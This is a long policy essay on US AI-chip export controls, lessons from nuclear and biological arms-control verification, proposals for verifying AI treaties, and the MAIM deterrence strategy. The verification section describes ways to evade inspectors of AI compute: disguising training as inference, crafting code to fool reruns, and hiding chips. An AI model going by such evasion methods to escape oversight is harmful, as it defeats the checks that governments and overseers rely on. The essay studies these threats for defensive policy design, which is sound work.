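The United States introduced broad controls on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage. Each time the United States tightened the controls, it was responding to a way around the previous rule.

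| Date | American action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them | Nvidia designs slightly slower chips that fall below the limits |
| October 2023 | Covers those chips, and Chinese-owned companies abroad | Chinese firms rent chips in other countries, and smugglers bring chips in |
| December 2024 | Adds high-speed memory and more chip-making equipment | China bans exports of some minerals to the United States |
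| January 2025 | Requires licences worldwide, with a cap on purchases by many countries | The Trump administration announces in May that it will rescind the rule |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms | The rule takes effect on 19 November |

Renting became important because the 2023 rule did not clearly forbid it. In earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had said that providing computing capacity was a service outside export controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of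 data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of Malaysia's new capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026. The rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator that was renting chips to such companies before the rule must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements.

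National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", with linked data centres counted together. A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

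The rule has some weak points. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. Because the same chips can run a video feed or train a frontier model, operators and inspectors face Lilienthal's problem of judging intentions. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had urged Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The rule also drops the January 2025 regulation's control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, although that control covered only unpublished models and was never in force.

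American policy has not been consistent either. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule and said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Yet in December 2025 President Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip as fast as the H100 and with more memory, in return for a quarter of the revenue. On the day the rule came out, CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that he had called selling China less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad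 thing".

### Whether the controls slow China

The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, but nobody can say by how much. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had little reason to flatter American policy, said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That winter DeepSeek nonetheless released a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, trained on about 2,000 of the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is so wide that it is difficult to judge how well the controls work.

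The long-term effect of the chip controls is even less certain. In January 2025 Nvidia argued that stricter rules would squander America's technological advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia would lose chip sales under such rules, but Chinese buyers who can't get American chips do have more reason to buy Huawei's. However, Beijing was supporting its own chip industry long before 2022 and would hardly have stopped if there had been no controls.

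Chip controls have also had a mixed effect on talks. Chinese officials complained about them at the first official American–Chinese talks on AI, in May 2024, and Beijing has repeatedly responded to new rules by limiting its mineral exports. In the autumn of 2025 the two governments suspended some of their newest controls as part of a trade truce. Chip controls can therefore be a bargaining tool, but Washington used them in that case to obtain rare earths, not limits on AI. CoCom operated throughout the negotiations over the NPT and the later missile treaties, so a country can withhold technology from a rival and still reach an agreement with it. However, the Soviet Union could already build its own nuclear weapons, and CoCom did not prevent it from negotiating as an equal. Chip controls do hold China back from equality in AI, which gives Beijing a reason to demand their removal before it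 discusses anything else.

### A threshold that shrinks

The IAEA has used the same basic quantities for uranium since 1980, because the amount of material in a bomb depends on physics. But AI companies keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the amount needed after t years is the original amount divided by r^t.

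Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how much it would need in later years if the requirement fell threefold or sixfold a year, and how long the training would take on rented chips just at the new American threshold. This assumes the chips do 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or about 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

| Years from now | Falls threefold a year | Time at the threshold | Falls sixfold a year | Time at the threshold |
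|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.5 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.7 months | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days |

A limit that makes the training impractical today would therefore permit it within three years, even with no smuggling and no cheating.

The rate is uncertain. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five to 14 months. At those rates, the requirement in the example could be between about 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. A sixfold reduction each year is slightly beyond the fast end of that range, though some later estimates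 are higher. Epoch measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as finding software flaws may fall at a different rate.

A regulator can lower the threshold each year, but the rules then cover more and more ordinary businesses and universities. It could also accept that the controls will weaken and use them to gain time. The companies with the most compute benefit from better methods too, so they would normally reach a new capability first and might use the time before others catch up to prepare defences against it.

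Open-weight models shorten that interval. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and in late 2025 it put the average lag at around three months. A country needs only enough chips to run a published model, so a limit on training compute does not stop it from using one.

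## Arms limits with and without inspection

Under the NPT, inspectors went into countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their own long-range forces in 1972, but neither agreed to let the other's inspectors in until 1987. Governments also agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons completely, but there have never been inspectors to check that ban.

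### From satellites to counted warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither provided for inspectors, which Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes to Soviet fears of espionage. Each side instead checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, radars and sensors, known as national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with these systems, for example by jamming a satellite, and not to deliberately conceal their forces.

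The method of checking shaped what the two sides limited. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so the agreement capped launchers without limiting warheads. Both sides fitted many of their missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the caps were in force.

Satellites could detect a violation, but the two sides could still argue about it. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

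The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. For 13 years, each country could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah. The inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no right to enter the plant. American officials had earlier demanded inspections of almost any site at short notice. They retreated from this demand once the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, because they did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants.

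The Soviet Union could keep its SS-25, a long-range missile that looked like the banned SS-20 from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts told the two missiles apart by detecting the neutrons their warheads gave off.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on where these weapons were and shared most of the signals that missiles transmit during test flights. START I counted each missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. The host country's crew opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the contents, so the inspectors could count the objects underneath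 without seeing their design.

According to Baker, the INF Treaty, START I and New START together led to only one accusation of serious, secret cheating. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned intermediate-range missile, and left the INF Treaty in 2019. This is a good record, but it may make inspection look more effective than it was, because neither side is widely thought to have tried to hide a large stock of extra weapons.

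New START ended for political reasons. The two sides had paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would respect the limits, but as Wasil and colleagues note, neither could confirm that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

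A limit can sometimes hold without inspection. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which reduced long-range forces, had no verification provisions of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russia's compliance once START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply because it could not easily afford a larger arsenal.

### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. He therefore thought the United States would lose little if Moscow cheated.

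The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale. From the mid-1970s, much of its biological weapons programme operated under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and its laboratories worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on a single day in early April. Most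 had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Defectors exposed the wider programme, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that seemed to make sense only for weapons, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. The visits did not produce a finding as undisputed as a count of missiles.

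Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations of suspicious sites to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and the country's defences against germ weapons. Supporters of the protocol replied that some checking was better than none. The United States also had secret biodefence projects to protect, which the New York Times revealed that September. In one of them, the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

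### How much openness a deal can bear

The American objection was that the inspections were both too weak and too intrusive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains how both can be true. An agreement has to make each side's forces visible enough for the other to catch cheating, but the same information can help an enemy plan an attack. If no level of openness would expose cheating without making an attack too great a risk, the rivals keep arming, even though a deal would save both of them money. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

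In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side got 4 if both showed restraint and 2 if both raced, and complying beat cheating once d, the chance of catching a cheat in time, exceeded 1/3. Now suppose that inspections good enough to achieve d also expose secrets, which lowers each side's payoff by kd whether or not it complies. An agreement that both sides keep then gives each side 4 − kd, which is better than racing only if d is below 2/k.

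If k is 4, an agreement is possible at any d between 1/3 and 1/2. If k is 8, each side would refuse inspections that raised d above 1/4, and a d of 1/4 is too low to deter cheating. No agreement is possible once k reaches 6.

The soft covers on missiles lowered k by letting inspectors count warheads without learning how they worked. Submarines probably helped as well, because a country with missiles hidden at sea risked less by revealing a list of its missile silos. The Soviet Union had no such protection when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946.

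In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, close inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. Cooperation is hardest when both are true, as in biology, where a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

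Inspection can sometimes work even when civilian factories are able to make materials for weapons. Ordinary chemical plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows inspectors into private factories, and its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Chemical companies had helped governments design the rules and try out inspections beforehand. The convention has also had serious failures. Syria, for example, joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons.

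AI resembles missiles in some ways and biology in others. Advanced chips are distinctive and expensive, and companies run them by the thousand in large buildings, so a government has a reasonable chance of finding them. It would find it much harder to tell whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. AI is also spreading into offices, laboratories and armed forces, where a close inspection could reveal almost anything.

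### What governments could check in AI

Baker, who did most of his study as a contractor for OpenAI, considers only rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. He is cautiously optimistic that compliance can be checked. States accepted inspectors near their centrifuges and missiles, and might accept them near data centres if engineers first find ways to check chips without exposing a company's models and data. Governments would also first need to start a limited inspection system that they can extend later, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

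Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost a similar amount or less, excluding the cost of redesigning chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates how small a data centre could be and still be found. Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. They think size and power consumption make it easy for governments to find sites with computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The new American threshold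 for renting compute to Chinese companies, about 750 H100s, falls in the uncertain range.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that chips are being used as declared, and that nobody is using known data centres in undeclared ways or hiding others. For large projects, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months, they propose six largely independent layers of checks. These would be security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

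Inspectors could check a training run by repeating parts of it. The company would keep a secure record of the run, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. If the company had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, 45 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. The IAEA aims for the same probability when it checks the most sensitive nuclear material. But AI chips do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, and a company could design code or data to fool a partial rerun.

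Rerunning declared work cannot reveal training that the company left out of its records. Inspectors would also have to use measurements such as power use to estimate how much computing a site had done, and compare that estimate with the total in the records. Small percentage errors matter at a large site, as they do at a large plutonium plant. If inspectors can measure the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s only to within 5 per cent, the company could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

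Engineers have begun to test and design some of these tools. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference (running a finished model) and other work. Some of the recordings contain training hidden inside work declared as inference, a deception inspectors would need to catch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, which exists only as a schematic design, that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips for later checking.

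| What inspectors would use | What it could show | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, electricity records and intelligence | Where large data centres are | Exists |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false records | Exists in other fields |
| Chip registers and site visits | How many chips a declared site holds | Exists for nuclear material, proposed for chips |
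| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Early prototypes |
| Reruns of selected training | Whether the records are accurate | Proposed, with unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | Proposed |
| Secure records made by the chips | Which programs ran | Basic security features exist, but not versions that could withstand a hostile government |

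The methods that need no new technology can find buildings and people, but reveal less about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think companies or governments could probably get around the technical checks until engineers have built and attacked those checks much more thoroughly. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough for these checks would take two to five years to develop. They said in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress.

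Even with perfect records, inspectors could not tell whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors measure physical things against agreed standards, while AI researchers have no accepted way to detect a system's harmful behaviour in advance. An agreement can limit training compute, much as SALT limited launchers, because inspectors might be able to measure it. But a company could keep to that limit and still make its models more dangerous by other means.

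### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out an early draft of a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes into much more detail. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while allowing people to continue using existing models. These are its main limits:

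| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an older model further | Banned |
| New training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Connecting chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

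The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V3, its late-2024 model. The limit on chips is meant to make it impractical to break the ceiling outside monitored sites. In favourable conditions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, and each could veto any decision. Within 120 days, every member country would move all its larger groups of chips into declared sites and register them. Inspectors would stay at the sites and could use cameras, measure power use, or require connections between chips to be slow enough to allow inference but not large-scale training. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country could also face up to 20 inspections a year of suspicious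 sites elsewhere, with 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

A serious weakness of the draft is that the council must agree unanimously to these extra inspections, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. No country has ever demanded one, which suggests that doing so is politically hard even when the rules favour it. The two countries would still have inspectors at each other's declared sites and could use their own intelligence agencies. But a country that cheated would do so at secret sites, as Iraq did when inspectors mainly watched its declared ones.

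Better training methods would weaken the compute limits, so the draft also bans research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and it would restrict work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think governments could interview many leading researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. They concede that a small group using ordinary computers would be harder to find. The research ban resembles the ban on biological weapons, since a few people can do forbidden work in a place that looks harmless, and governments might learn of it only from a defector.

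AI systems that do research pose a similar problem. The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues doubted that the models of August 2025 could themselves do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that if later models can, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use them, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

The draft's enforcement measures start with sanctions and travel bans and allow cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort, including against countries outside the agreement. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, but a nuclear-armed government whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise. The draft justifies these attacks under the right to self-defence in the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would reject that argument, because the Charter refers to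 an armed attack and the target might only have trained a model. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already take such action against nuclear programmes, and that stating the rules openly would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse.

A country could leave after a year's notice, but first it would have to surrender its larger groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. The draft lets members keep those chips, so one that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run almost at once. Destroying the chips instead would give other members much more warning, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI services. Scher and colleagues mention a compromise in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's data centres, but both countries would be tempted to use the switches as a weapon in a war.

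The plan's proponents admit that it would make the United States lose its lead in AI, hold back useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments more power to watch researchers and companies. They argue that a race to superintelligence is worse, because it could kill everyone or leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. How far this justifies the plan's drawbacks depends on how likely those outcomes are. The proponents say that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to accept the plan.

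Scher and colleagues accept that governments will not sign such an agreement now, and suggest building up to it in stages. One version would first register the largest data centres, those with more than 100,000 H100s, and reach smaller sites as inspectors became better at finding them. This follows the way nuclear inspection developed. But a staged approach would also warn anyone planning to cheat that inspectors were coming, giving them time to split up and hide their chips.

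## Deterrence in place of agreement

Governments that cannot agree on inspections can still threaten each other. Many strategists think the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war mainly because each expected the other to retaliate and destroy it. In 2025 three Americans proposed using a similar fear to stop any country from taking sole control of superintelligence.

### How nuclear deterrence became more stable

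For most of the 1950s both countries relied on bombers, which they kept on fairly few airfields. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, warned in 1959 that owning the bomb did not by itself deter anyone, because an enemy would care only about the weapons left after it had struck first. If both sides' bombers were vulnerable, each had a reason to attack early in a crisis, because the side that waited might lose its ability to retaliate.

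The United States responded by putting missiles where an attacker would struggle to destroy them. The first submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the air force began placing Minuteman missiles in underground silos in 1962. The Soviet Union built similar forces later in the decade. Strategists call these second-strike forces because they can survive a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker.

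Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, turned this idea into a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy. Under "assured destruction", American forces had to be able to absorb a full Soviet attack and then kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the population and destroy about three-quarters of industry. With 800 warheads, deaths would rise to 39 per cent, but industrial damage would increase by barely one percentage point. These figures helped McNamara resist the air force's requests for more missiles. American war plans were separate from these calculations and still aimed many weapons at Soviet forces.

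Assured destruction also made missile defence look dangerous. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 900 of a country's 1,000 warheads. A defence that can stop 100 warheads would then protect the attacker from everything the victim has left, though it would have done little against the full 1,000. A modest defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. A rival that sees one being built may fear an attack, and will probably build more missiles to overwhelm the defence.

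Johnson and McNamara put this argument to Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. But five years later Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each. The two governments later cut the limit to one site each. Soviet leaders may have accepted the American argument by then, or they may only have feared losing a race in defensive technology. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller hostile states.

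The ABM Treaty came 23 years after the first Soviet bomb test. In between, the United States and the Soviet Union built their second-strike forces, changed their doctrines and went through crises over Berlin and Cuba that could have ended in nuclear war.

Even under deterrence, a mistake could have started a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the error. Petrov was partly guessing, and another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. Soviet commanders could still have waited, because they would have had missiles at sea even if the attack had been real. This is the main protection that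 second-strike forces give against such errors. RAND (2018) warned that the nuclear balance relies on several conditions that may not hold as machines take over tasks that once needed people. For example, if computers became much better at finding submarines, waiting would again be risky.

### The MAIM proposal

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a country that lost control of it could destroy everybody. Since either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, the rivals will sabotage a project that seems close to success. If every government expects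 this, none should attempt such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

The response would escalate in steps. A government would start by spying on a rival's project and covertly disrupting it. If the rival carried on, the government could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is supposed to give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and share more information about what the data centres are doing.

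*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that countries should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. The reasoning is similar to that behind the ABM Treaty, because a country that makes its project impossible to sabotage may look as if it is preparing to dominate everyone else.

Alongside deterrence, the strategy aims for non-proliferation and competitiveness. Non-proliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of powerful models and building in protections against misuse. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, that the purpose was not to deny AI to other superpowers, and that the United States might even coordinate with China on non-proliferation.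 He feared that cutting China off from chips completely could give it a reason to invade Taiwan. To stay competitive, the United States would make more of its own chips, secure its supply of drones and adopt AI faster in its armed forces.

These aims are hard to reconcile. MAIM works best if each superpower can see into the other's AI projects and damage them, while non-proliferation requires those projects to be secure. In principle, a company could keep out criminals and still be open to Chinese or American intelligence, but few companies would want to design their security that way.

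### Retaliation and pre-emption

MAIM only partly fits the comparison with mutual assured destruction that its name suggests. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat to strike first. Mazarr had already criticised the idea with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

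| | Nuclear deterrence by the 1970s | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| **How a government would know** | Satellites and radars | Mainly espionage, until governments agree on inspections |
| **What the response does** | Devastates the attacker | Disrupts the project for an uncertain time |
| **Cost of waiting to be sure** | Low, if enough weapons would survive | Possibly very high |

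Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this. They say they meant the parallel as a teaching aid, that MAIM rests on pre-emption, and that it only has to hold for some years, until governments can build something easier to verify. They point out that nuclear deterrence has lasted though its theoretical conditions were never fully met. But if MAIM is a system of pre-emption, its closest Cold War parallel is the 1950s, when vulnerable bombers gave each side a reason to attack early.

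### Seeing a bid in time

A government must detect an attempt to build superintelligence before it can stop it. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, as the work on verification showed, but they are an imperfect measure of progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because much of the advance came from better algorithms. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once. Their spying could raise tensions, because an agent who learns how close a rival has come may also learn how to build the same system.

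Arnold worries about errors in both directions. American analysts might miss a new model design, or see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival makes a bid in a given year. Analysts would detect a bid 90 per cent of the time, and in a year without one they would wrongly report a bid 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a correct alarm would be 4.5 per cent and the chance of a false one 4.75 per cent, so slightly more than half of all alarms would be false.

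Supporters of MAIM reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that governments would spy on each other and fear the worst even if no one had proposed a doctrine. They expect agreed inspections to reduce the errors. This is a reasonable defence of more openness, but a weaker defence of threatening sabotage. In 1983 a false alarm did no harm because an officer could dismiss it. Under MAIM, a government may think that waiting for better evidence means losing its only chance to act.

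It is also unclear when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a line that no country should cross, meaning a huge number of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote on his own behalf and not the institute's, objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research, which even its developers may not have predicted. Abecassis also finds the argument circular, because MAIM's supporters would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

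Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also think a vague red line can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack that blacked out American cities would be obvious to everyone, whereas two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and honestly disagree about whether people were still directing the research.

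### Whether sabotage would be enough

The case for sabotage rests on how concentrated frontier AI is. Companies need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and they wrote in September 2025 that security at most AI laboratories was remarkably lax.

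Critics doubt that sabotage would do lasting damage. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. Abecassis adds that in war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either. A few exercises cannot settle the matter, and the players may have underestimated what real agencies can do.

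Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gave each country 4, and a country that raced alone got 5. If a racer whose project is sabotaged merely falls back to 4, racing is never worse than restraint, however likely the sabotage.

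The threat of sabotage can deter a racer if being sabotaged would leave it worse off than holding back. If sabotage would leave the racer with a payoff of 2, it should hold back once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds a third. But its rival must notice the project, decide to act and then succeed. If each step is 70 per cent likely, given the one before, the overall chance is 34 per cent, which is just enough. If each is 60 per cent likely, the overall chance is 22 per cent, which is too low to deter the racer.

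Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. The government would have to spend money on protecting its project that it could have spent on research, and this would reveal its intentions. They may be right that the threat would delay the project, but that is a weaker claim than saying it would deter the government from racing.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

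Governments have usually launched preventive attacks only against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In 1963 Kennedy sounded out Khrushchev about stopping China from getting the bomb. Khrushchev was not interested, and the United States did not attack on its own, although China could not then have struck American cities.

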